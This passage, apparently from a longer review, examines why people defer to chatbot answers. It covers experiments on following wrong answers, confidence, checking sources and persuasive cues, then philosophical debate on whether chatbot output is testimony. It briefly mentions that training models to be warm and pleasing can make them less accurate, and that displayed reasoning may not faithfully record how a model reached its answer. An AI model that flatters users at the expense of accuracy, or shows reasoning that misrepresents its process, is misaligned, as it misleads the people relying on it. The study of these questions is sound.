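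People may be more likely to copy an AI's answers about film trivia than in a dispute over money. They have little reason to remember what colour a turtle was, and participants may assume that the researchers supplied the AI for them to use. The experiments also didn't include an AI that was usually right, so we can't tell from them how often people would suspend judgment if they had one. The copying doesn't show that participants were unreasonable, because nobody had told them that the AI was nearly always wrong.

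### Confidence

People who let a source settle a question should feel confident in the answer. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people working alone were 65.3% confident on average, and people with the chatbot were 77.0% confident. Some of this increase was warranted. Averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and it did not reliably fall when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

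In Study 3, people rated their confidence after each answer. They were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, although their more confident answers were still more likely to be right.

The contrast was sharper on the film questions. In the one experiment that measured confidence, Marcoccia and colleagues found that average confidence without payment rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. The extra confidence cannot have come from being right more often.

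Confidence ratings don't show why a person is confident. She may trust the chatbot, or its explanation may have made sense to her, and only the first reflects the chatbot's authority. Asking for ratings may also change behaviour. People without AI declined to answer far fewer questions in this experiment than in the others, perhaps because a low rating gave them another way to say they were guessing.

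### Checking the sources

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer on another page has not yet accepted it on the chatbot's word alone. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. People could click a button below the answer to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

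About 28% of participants opened no other source during the experiment. Not counting other AI tools, 82 people visited web pages for all six questions and 63 for none, so whether someone checked depended largely on the person. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less, and people were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right.

That last result limits what we can learn from whether someone checked a particular answer, since a person who checks everything would have checked Maya's answer whatever it was. People may also open a page without being guided by it. Those who visited more web pages were no more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that many treated a single page that agreed with the chatbot as enough. The extension recorded which pages people opened, but not what they read there.

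These people probably checked more than most. The search button was a reminder to check, and they knew the researchers were recording their visits. Many others had quit the survey when they learned they would have to install the extension.

Outside experiments, people open sources much less often. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults, 58% of whom made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. The Decoder reports that people clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of these searches. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. They were also more likely to end their session after seeing a summary (26% against 16%).

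These figures do not show that people believed the summaries. Many searches are for trivial facts that nobody would check, and a person may ignore a summary without clicking on anything. The searches that produce summaries also differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not fully explain the difference in clicks. But hardly anyone follows the links to sources, so the links provide little protection in practice.

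### What people say to the chatbot

People sometimes tell a chatbot outright that they regard it as an authority. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. One of its scales was "authority projection", meaning that the user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive.

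In a mild case, the user occasionally defers to the AI on a particular subject, for instance by writing "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, the user regularly puts the AI's judgment above her own. In a severe case, she submits to it as she would to a ruler or a god. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, mild cases occur in about 1 in 175 conversations, moderate cases in 1 in 8,500 and severe cases in 1 in 3,900.

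Severe cases were more common than moderate ones, which is odd, but the descriptions suggest why. Users in the severe group called the chatbot "Master", "owner" or "daddy" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this may be role play, and much of it concerns authority over what to do rather than what to believe. The mild cases are closer to Maya's, but the ratings may be least accurate for them. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so a conversation that a human rated "none" and the model rated "mild" would count as agreement.

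The figure of 1 in 175 is compatible with the laboratory finding that people followed about four wrong answers in five, because the two measure different things. The conversation study counts people who express deference, and most people who defer to a source have no reason to say so. Its denominator also includes many conversations about matters such as coding, where the question of authority hardly comes up.

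Maya's conversation would almost certainly have counted as "none", because it contained only a question about a deposit and an answer. She stopped thinking about the email outside the conversation. A friend could find out why by reminding her that the landlord had promised in writing to return the money. If Maya replied that she had forgotten about the promise and now wasn't sure, tiredness or inattention would be the more likely explanation. If she replied that the promise made no difference because the chatbot had said the landlord could keep the deposit, she would be treating the chatbot as an authority.

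## What makes a chatbot look like an authority

If Maya did treat the chatbot as an authority, she must have relied on cues such as its tone and the reasons it gave, because she couldn't see how accurate its answer was. Such a cue is worth following only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones do. Experimenters can test whether a cue sways people by changing it and keeping the content the same, but that doesn't show whether the cue tracks accuracy.

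### Confident wording, length and detail

A person's confident tone is some evidence that they are right. People are embarrassed when they say "definitely" and turn out to be wrong, so many save the word for things they know. Detail is also evidence, because a person who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say. Neither constraint applies to a chatbot, which can write a page on anything. Its fluency doesn't indicate accuracy either, since its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones.

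*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how the tone and length of a model's answer affect people's estimates of the chance that it is right. The models it used have since been replaced by newer ones. In one experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to write each answer in several styles. Some versions began "I am sure" and others "I am somewhat sure", and they ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations of around a hundred. People gave higher estimates when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, though neither was related to whether the answer was right, because every question appeared in every style.

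The extra length didn't help people judge the answers. Readers were scored on how often they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They scored 57% with bare statements and 54% with long explanations, which is no real difference, and about 60% with the explanations that the models wrote by default. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers would have scored 75% to 78%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary prose conveyed little of it to readers.

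Tone can also affect how closely people check a chatbot's reasoning. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether a pictured scene was morally acceptable. Confident words like "definitely" and "without doubt" did not change how far people agreed with the verdict or how much they said they trusted the system. But compared with neutral wording, they cut the odds that a person would report an error in the reasoning by almost 40%. That figure includes reasoning with no errors, so people may have become less likely to object to anything, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

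### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and show the user these steps or a summary under a label such as "thinking". Writing the steps often helps the model reach a right answer, but the displayed steps may not be a faithful record of how it got there.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display helps give chatbots authority in two stages. First, text in which a system considers an assumption and then revises it resembles a person thinking, so the system seems to have a mind. That alone wouldn't make anyone defer to it, since we wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose or interpret a contract. The reader must also believe that the system is better at the task than she is. The paper therefore calls anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that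 aren't human, "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. Anthropomorphism allows people to think of the chatbot as something that could judge for them, and the belief that it is better at the task gives them a reason to let it. The paper traces this belief partly to decades of publicity about machines that match or beat human experts.

Lack and colleagues argue this but did not run an experiment to test it. Other researchers have tested parts of the argument, mostly without setting out to.

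*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested a situation close to Maya's. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company had hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same education and experience scores as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw a personality fit score, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. Participants made each prediction on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. They earned money for correct predictions.

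When people had the extra score, their final prediction agreed with the AI's 77.3% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% if they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% if they saw long reasoning. Having the extra score raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without displayed reasoning, but only by 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long. Showing the reasoning therefore removed between a tenth and a fifth of the benefit of having information the AI lacked. People still used most of what they knew, but they had the extra score on the screen and a reminder that the AI didn't have it, whereas Maya had to remember for herself that the chatbot had never seen her email.

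A smaller experiment gives a more favourable picture. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. People had to say whether each answer was right, and the researchers varied what appeared beside it:

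| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, because people who saw it accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Each figure comes from only 25 people, so differences of a few points mean very little, and even the apparent advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance.

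The two experiments' results may differ because they involved different kinds of mistakes. When an AI gets a physics problem wrong, its working may contain a visible error. In the hiring task, every step of the reasoning could be correct and still lead to the wrong candidate, because one score was missing. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted errors in pieces of moral reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of the pieces that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the pieces that had no errors. Maya's answer also had something missing, and reading the chatbot's reasons more carefully would not have revealed the landlord's promise.

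### Human-like manner

These experiments show that displayed reasoning can change what people accept, but not that it does so by making the system seem to have a mind. The evidence for Lack and colleagues' first stage is mixed. *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of people seeking help from a chatbot, found that visible "thinking" and its framing affected how warm, empathetic and competent the chatbot seemed. But *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable effect on perceived intelligence from adding a short panel of reasons to an AI assistant on a Reddit page. With 270 participants and such a brief panel, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

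The second stage has better support. If seeming human increases trust only by making a chatbot seem more capable, then making it more human-like without making it seem more capable should not reliably increase trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In their study, 2,400 people in six countries had live conversations with different versions of one chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response time, and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version was neutral and factual.

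People rated the first version as more human-like, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but not as more intelligent or competent. They did not trust it more in every country, whether the researchers asked about trust or measured it in a game with real money. Features that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. Mao and colleagues found a compatible pattern. Participants who rated the assistant as more intelligent also tended to rate it as more able, honest and well-meaning. When the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, participants who found it more human-like tended to rate it as more well-meaning, but not as more able or honest. These correlations can't show which judgment came first.

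*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that human-like voices and faces did make AI systems seem more competent. A voice may be a stronger cue than an emoji. Ratings in the newer experiment may also have had little room to rise, because 90% of people in a preliminary study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues already rated a chatbot as at least somewhat intelligent.

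A chatbot's friendly manner is not evidence that it is accurate. The developer can produce this manner with an instruction, and Palod and colleagues cite research suggesting that training models to be warm and pleasing can make them less accurate.

### Citations and placement

Citations make it look as if someone else supports the answer and the reader could check it. Being able to check can reassure even readers who never do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, even though hovering over a link counted as checking.

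In this experiment, the researchers found even the relevant citations by searching with the finished answer, so those citations played no part in producing it. Other people saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. They trusted these answers less than those with relevant links, and when they had checked the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

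*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found readers less discerning. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, links increased trust in AI search answers about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Both results make sense if readers judge a link by its appearance. A web address about football looks wrong under an answer about vaccines, but an invented address can look plausible.

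Citations may still be a weak sign of accuracy in ordinary use, because a chatbot that looks things up tends to make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the sources it finds, and audits of AI search disagree about how credible those are. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the websites cited in Google's AI summaries were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results on the same page. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI search referred people to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did. Neither comparison shows whether a particular source supports the claim next to it, which a reader can check only by opening the source.

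Search engines also put AI answers at the top of the page, where people are used to finding the best result, and what people read first may influence how they read the rest. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this with 2,004 people and mock search pages about disputed health topics. An AI summary moved people's attitudes towards its own position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased this effect slightly, but made no reliable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Where a summary appears therefore seems to matter much less than whether there is one.

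Google usually puts a summary at the top of the page whatever its quality, so its position doesn't show that the answer is good. Whether Google shows a summary depends partly on how people phrase their searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that summaries were more likely for longer searches and for those that began with a question word.

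### Breadth and past success

Chatbots routinely answer both legal and medical questions, though a solicitor who also offered to diagnose a rash would lose some credibility. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Steven Shaw, one of the researchers behind the puzzle experiments, describes AI as "an expert across all sorts of different domains" that is available at any time. He notes that human experts know one field and are often busy.

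Mao and colleagues tested a small version of this cue. One version of their assistant only summarised a Reddit post, while the other also labelled the post's topic and checked its facts. People noticed that the second version did more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent. Three functions on one page cover much less than a chatbot that can discuss leases, rashes and poetry, so the experiment does not show how much that wider range impresses people.

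Lack and colleagues warn that people infer too much from a system's breadth and past success. They use the term "fallacy of composition" for seeing a system do well on one task and assuming that it can do others. For example, a program that detects pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at detecting rarer diseases. The inference is more reasonable when a general chatbot has done well on many subjects, which is some evidence that it will do well on the next. But that record is weak evidence that it will do well on a question like Maya's, which depends partly on the email.

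A user's own experience ought to be the best cue to a chatbot's reliability, but users often don't find out whether its answers were right. Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. If the prediction is always wrong by ten minutes, the machine's owner soon learns to ignore it, because she sees when each wash ends. But if Maya gets 50 answers about tenancy law from a chatbot and never finds out whether they were right, she knows only that they sounded good.

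Even when she does find out, a short run of right answers proves little. A source that is wrong 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering ten independent questions in a row correctly (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten right answers therefore rule out a very poor source but not a mediocre one. They are also useful evidence only if the earlier questions resemble the new one, which may be harder, since people tend to ask about easy things more often than hard ones.

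The evidence that good experiences build trust is indirect. Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI trusted its search answers more than other people did. Good experiences with those answers may explain this, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it often.

### Live dialogue and the belief that machines are objective

A chatbot's reply usually appears a few words at a time, like speech. German researchers tested the effect of this in a February 2024 experiment with 1,059 people. They asked participants to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Some participants then watched a chat unfold gradually, with signs that the other party was typing. Others saw the same information all at once, under headings. Half of each group thought the information came from a chatbot, and half thought it came from a human scientist.

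People found text more objective when it unfolded live than when it appeared all at once, whichever source they thought it had. They also found it more credible. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a human-like conversation would make either source seem less impartial. They suggest that a quick reply may seem honest because it leaves little time to prepare something misleading. The headings may also have made a difference, since only the static version had them. The live version was no more accurate, because both versions had the same content.

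Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and as more objective. They also found the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96), although the chatbot gave the same information. The researchers had also expected people to trust the chatbot more, because of what psychologists call the machine heuristic, the belief that machines follow rules and have no feelings or interests, and so give more objective answers than people do. Lack and colleagues think this belief is part of what makes chatbots seem superior.

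Li and Aral found a similar difference when they labelled identical text as either AI output or ordinary search results. People trusted it less with the AI label, although this result, unlike their others, was no longer statistically significant in one of their checks. Psychologists call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion. It can arise when people see a program make a mistake, or when they think a task needs human judgment. Advising someone about a friend's sunscreen may seem to need that judgment more than long division does.

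So the label "AI" does not by itself give an answer authority, and may reduce it. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that people are in awe of machines.

### Low trust and high follow rates

People can trust chatbots less than scientists and still follow a chatbot's answers, because they are usually deciding whether it knows more than they do. When participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment consulted a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about four times in five. The lower trust in chatbots comes from a different comparison, between some German participants' ratings of a chatbot and others' ratings of a scientist. Maya could think that a solicitor would be far more reliable than the chatbot and still think that the chatbot knew more about deposits than she did. The chatbot's rating of 5.11 out of 7 is also above the midpoint of the scale, so it hardly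 amounts to distrust.

Trust also comes in degrees, but a person often has to pick one answer. Suppose I think a chatbot has a 60% chance of getting a puzzle right and I have a 40% chance on my own. I should then choose its answer every time, even though I trust it only modestly. Something like this may have happened in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, where people chose the model's answer 82% of the time although it was right only about half the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer would have been right in 39%. These people mostly lacked specialist knowledge, so distrusting the model more would not have helped them much.

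A less flattering explanation is that people who are suspicious of AI in general may forget this when a particular answer reads well, just as Park and colleagues' participants overlooked more errors in confident prose without reporting more trust. Follow rates also cover only people who chose to consult the chatbot, whereas the German ratings came from all participants, none of whom had to act on the advice.

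Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has de facto authority. On the same day that she stopped thinking about the email, Maya might have sincerely said in a survey that she didn't much trust chatbots.

### How well each cue indicates accuracy

| Cue | Effect on readers | Value as a sign of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent wording | Hard to isolate, because nearly all chatbot prose has it | None |
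| Confident wording | Raises confidence in the answer; people report fewer errors | Weak in ordinary chatbot prose |
| Length and detail | Raise confidence in the answer | None found |
| Displayed reasoning | Raises agreement, even among people who know something the AI doesn't | Some if the mistake is in the steps; little if a fact is missing |
| Citations | Raise stated trust; one works as well as five | Weak until the reader opens them |
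| Live dialogue | Makes the text seem more objective | None |
| Human-like manner | Makes the chatbot seem human but not more competent; effect on trust varies by country | None, and possibly negative |
| Breadth across subjects | People notice it, but it did not reliably raise perceived intelligence | Weak for any particular question |
| Top of the search results | Small effect on attitudes | None |
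| A run of good answers | Frequent users trust AI more, but the cause is unclear | Good if the run is long, the questions were similar and the user learned which answers were right |

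## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony

People learned their habits of trust by dealing with other people, and those habits may not suit a chatbot, which has no reputation to lose. Whether they suit a chatbot depends partly on whether its answers count as testimony.

Many philosophers think a person may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Few would say the same about the reading on a dial she found in a field. If the chatbot's answer is testimony, Maya may have needed no evidence that the chatbot was reliable. The classification also affects who is to blame if the answer is false. Maya can blame a solicitor for telling her something false, but if a gauge misleads her, she can blame only its maker or herself.

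### Why people may believe what others tell them

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, contrasts two cases. In one, a friend who is honest and usually right tells you that the main road is closed. In the other, a new neighbour tells you, and you have no evidence about whether the neighbour is reliable. In both cases you believe it, and the road is closed. Nearly everyone would say that you were justified in believing the friend, but philosophers disagree about the neighbour.

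Reductionists say you weren't justified, because a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. They hold that testimony gets its force from other sources, such as memory, perception and inference. DuVall traces the view to David Hume, who thought our confidence in witnesses rests entirely on finding that their reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern reductionist, calls it gullible to presume that a speaker is trustworthy. She thinks a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend tells me she has seen flying saucers, she may be joking, mistaken or right. I should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent on the subject.

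Strict reductionism may leave people knowing very little because, as DuVall notes, most of our evidence that people are reliable comes from what others have told us.

Non-reductionists say that you were justified in believing the neighbour. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) defines the view as the claim that testimony is a basic source of justification, so beliefs based on it are presumptively justified. A reason for doubt, such as a grin from the neighbour, can defeat the presumption. Non-reductionists explain the presumption in different ways. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that people have matching natural tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Tyler Burge, a contemporary philosopher, argues that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally present the truth.

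On the assurance view, which Richard Moran defends, a speaker's assurance is itself a reason to believe her. When a neighbour tells you that the road is closed, she vouches for it and invites you to take her word, and you can complain to her if she was wrong. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) discusses an example in which Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open. By saying yes, she personally assures him that it is. Sam also takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer reads 38.2°C. Its makers may have assured him that it generally works, but nobody has assured him that this reading is right.

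A difficulty for the assurance view is that swindlers also vouch for what they say. An assurance gives the hearer someone to blame if the claim is false, but it is evidence of truth only if people who give assurances tend to be right. An eavesdropper, who has been given no assurance, can often learn as much as the intended hearer.

### Speakers without beliefs or intentions

Reductionism is the easiest of these accounts to apply to chatbots. Fricker's requirement of sincerity makes little sense for a system that may have no beliefs, but a user can still collect evidence of its competence. DuVall concludes that automatic trust in chatbots is unjustified under reductionism, non-reductionism and a mixture of the two, although a chatbot can count as a credible expert in the right conditions.

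Whether non-reductionism covers chatbots depends on why testimony deserves trust by default. Reid's explanation relies on human nature, so a chatbot would need some substitute for it. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, quotes He and Yang's proposal that belief in a machine's statement is justified by default if the machine robustly shows artificial counterparts of truthfulness and caution. A chatbot that gives wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones seems to lack that caution.

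Burge's explanation is more favourable to chatbots, since their answers are intelligible and present things as true. *Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) builds on Burge's work to argue that chatbots can testify. But the argument from intelligibility was stronger when only people could write intelligible paragraphs, because a reader could then assume that somebody had thought about the subject.

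The assurance view fits chatbots worst, because vouching for something means accepting responsibility for it. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the reasons for thinking machines can't be responsible for their actions also suggest that machines can't answer for the truth of their outputs. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. *AI assertion* similarly holds that something can assert only if those who deal with it can impose sanctions on it.

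Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which a language model can't plausibly have. If so, the chatbot never said that Maya's landlord could keep her deposit, and she read that meaning into its output. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that the right theory of human language already covers chatbots. They point out that even a person's words can differ from what she means. For example, someone who says "Tuesday" when she means Thursday has still said Tuesday.

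Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take a middle position. They think the objections to treating chatbots as capable of assertion are weighty, but that the idea deserves to be taken seriously, and they propose treating chatbots as "proto-assertors".

Whatever the outcome of the dispute about meaning, Maya might learn something from a chatbot's answer, even one that, strictly speaking, meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can use a chatbot's outputs to gain true beliefs and even knowledge.

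### The answer as an instrument reading

Faria describes the orthodox view as treating a chatbot as at most an instrument, like a thermometer. On this view, a testifier must believe what it says, intend to testify, bear responsibility, be a proper object of trust and be able to assert things, and a chatbot can meet none of these conditions. Faria rejects both claims.

The list of requirements is open to challenge. Jennifer Lackey restricts testimony to persons, but she thinks a creationist teacher can testify to the theory of evolution without believing it. She also counts some private diaries as testimony, although their writers never meant anyone to read them. Freiman and Miller report that Billy Wheeler asks why, if testimony doesn't require belief, an instrument can't testify.

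Sanford Goldberg gives a better reason for distinguishing instruments from speakers. He thinks relying on a thermometer is only as reasonable as the user's grounds for doing so, such as its record or its manufacturer's reputation. When Sam relies on Penny, how well justified his belief is also depends on how well she formed hers. If she guessed that the clinic was open, his belief is less justified, even though he did nothing wrong. Goldberg later allowed that instrument makers follow standards that give users legitimate expectations, but he still held that only a testifier's cognitive processes can pass justification on to the hearer. Freiman and Miller reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that something without a psychology can't testify.

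They also argue that people sometimes act as instruments. In their example, a policeman on patrol wants to know how his wife is. A paperboy asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. The wife shouts back that she is fine, and her message returns the same way. She alone is responsible for its truth, while the others are responsible for passing it on accurately.

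Ernest Sosa reaches a similar position by treating testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge. In Sosa's view, we rely on speakers, as we rely on gauges, to track the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, and that gauges track the truth only because people keep adjusting them. Even the standard second comes from averaging several atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates.

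A chatbot's answer is an unusual instrument reading because it consists of sentences. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), Freiman objects that accounts of instruments concern signs and indicators rather than sentences. Maya had to understand an explanation of her lease, which takes a different skill from reading a dial. But this difference doesn't entitle her to believe the explanation by default, so Goldberg's point about needing her own grounds may still apply.

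### The answer as someone else's testimony

A railway station's automated announcements don't come from a speaker who knows the train times. Fricker calls them "fake testimony". Yet she thinks a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated needn't lose her grounds for believing it, because the announcement still passes on what is known. A chatbot might similarly pass on the testimony of its makers, or of the people who wrote its training text.

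The chatbot's makers are unlikely to be the ones testifying, because none of them has any view about Maya's deposit. At the railway, by contrast, somebody decided when the train would leave. Like the thermometer's makers, the chatbot's makers could at most vouch for the system's general reliability.

The people who wrote the training text did have views about deposits in general. However, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on their writing inherits the products of their testimony but not their standing as testifiers. Writers correct themselves and one another, which helps keep a body of writing accurate. On this account, a model's training supports its answers only if the effects of those corrections survive in the model. Otherwise the writers have only influenced it. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more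 consistently than who said what or which reasons for doubt applied. If so, the chatbot may reproduce the usual rule about cleaning and repairs but lose an exception that some writer attached to it.

The idea works better when a chatbot looks up a page and reports it accurately, because the chatbot then resembles the paperboy, and whoever wrote the page is responsible for its content. But even a good page about deposits doesn't mention Maya's landlord, so when the chatbot applies the rule to her case, that step isn't any author's testimony.

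### The answer as quasi-testimony or testimony proper

Freiman and Miller propose a new category, quasi-testimony. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if the designers built the machine to produce it in a way that people experience much as they experience testimony, and if it conforms to a norm like the one for human testimony in the same setting. An automated airport announcement can qualify. Wheeler and Philip Nickel had required that the machine be capable of insincerity, which Freiman and Miller think is too strict because it would exclude the airport announcement. They accept that machines can be insincere in a sense. For example, a call centre's system may tell a caller that she is third in line because its designers think this number will keep her waiting.

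If a tenancy adviser ought to ask about earlier promises before answering, the chatbot broke that norm by not asking. On a strict reading of the requirement about norms, its answer to Maya therefore wasn't quasi-testimony. This is an odd result, because a careless adviser's answer would still have been testimony.

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), Freiman drops this requirement. He says that a person gains knowledge from a chatbot by "AI-testimony" under four conditions:

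1. The output states a proposition, or she can infer one from it.
2. An AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
3. She experiences the output much as she would experience a person's testimony.
4. The proposition is true.

As they stand, these conditions are too weak for knowledge, because a chatbot's lucky guess could satisfy them all. Freiman thinks responsibility for a false output lies with the many people and institutions behind the system, but he leaves the question of how to divide it among them for later work.

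Christopher Green thinks no new category is needed. As Freiman and Miller explain, he argues that two beliefs belong in the same category if they have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the hearer and feel the same to her. Maya uses the same ability to read a chatbot's answer as she would to read an adviser's letter. But critics deny that the resulting beliefs have the same epistemic status, since only the adviser can vouch for what she wrote.

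Wheeler thinks the norms for telling are separate from the norms for believing, which would help Green here. In Wheeler's analogy, Jim steals a diamond and sells it to Jill, who asks no questions. Both do wrong, but they break different rules, and if Jim had deceived Jill about where the diamond came from, she might have done nothing wrong. If Wheeler is right, a machine could testify even if the norms for tellers don't apply to it, and the hearer's justification would depend only on the norms for believers. An assurance theorist would reject the analogy, because on the assurance view the speaker's responsibility is part of what gives the hearer a reason to believe.

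### Bell's alternative to a new concept

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects to this approach of revising old concepts or inventing new ones. He thinks it does little to answer the questions that lead people to want those concepts. Suppose someone has to choose between two chatbots on a subject she knows nothing about. Philosophers have useful advice about choosing between two human experts, such as comparing their records and looking for signs of bias. Redefining "authority" to include machines doesn't show that this advice applies to them, because humans and machines may be very different kinds of authority.

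A new definition can also exclude cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who generates several AI essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in. Her professor realises that an AI wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Since the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition, although it seems a good example of what he wanted to study.

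Bell suggests treating the AI as if it were a human testifier, as scientists do with models, unless it obviously differs from a human in a way that matters to the question. He adapts three conditions from Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. The human and the AI must share observable features. In the human, those features must produce or justify whatever we are interested in, such as our being right to defer. And there must be no known difference that would prevent the features from doing the same in the AI.

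Bell illustrates the method with Amber Ross's argument about AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. Patients often can't follow a doctor's reasoning either, and they may still be right to defer, so opacity alone doesn't rule out deferring to an AI. Applying conditions from the human case to AI takes care. One of John Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert is that the layperson hasn't done the reasoning herself. A crude version for AI would let people defer whenever nobody had done the task before, even if anyone could do it easily. Bell suggests going back to the human case to look for the feature that the crude version left out.

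The person we compare a chatbot to can also be unusual. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, Bell suggests imagining a nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. For Maya, we might imagine a stranger who has read thousands of guides to tenancy law, answers every question at once, loses nothing by being wrong and hasn't seen her papers. Most people would take such a stranger seriously about the usual rules, but wouldn't let him decide whether those rules settled their own case. This comparison is useful even if we haven't decided whether a chatbot testifies.

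The method can't show whether Maya may trust the chatbot by default. Applying its third condition requires deciding whether any difference between chatbots and people matters, and theories of testimony differ on that. On the assurance view, a chatbot's inability to take responsibility matters a great deal. Bell accepts that his approach is less suited to questions about how AI systems work internally, though he thinks it can help indirectly by clarifying what role a system plays.

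### Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority

Even if a chatbot can't testify, it might have the authority of belief that Zagzebski extends to instruments. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has considered a more general argument that a machine can't be an epistemic authority. As Mizrahi summarises it, the argument is that an authority must know or understand much more about a subject than a novice does, and that knowledge and understanding require states such as belief, which language models lack.

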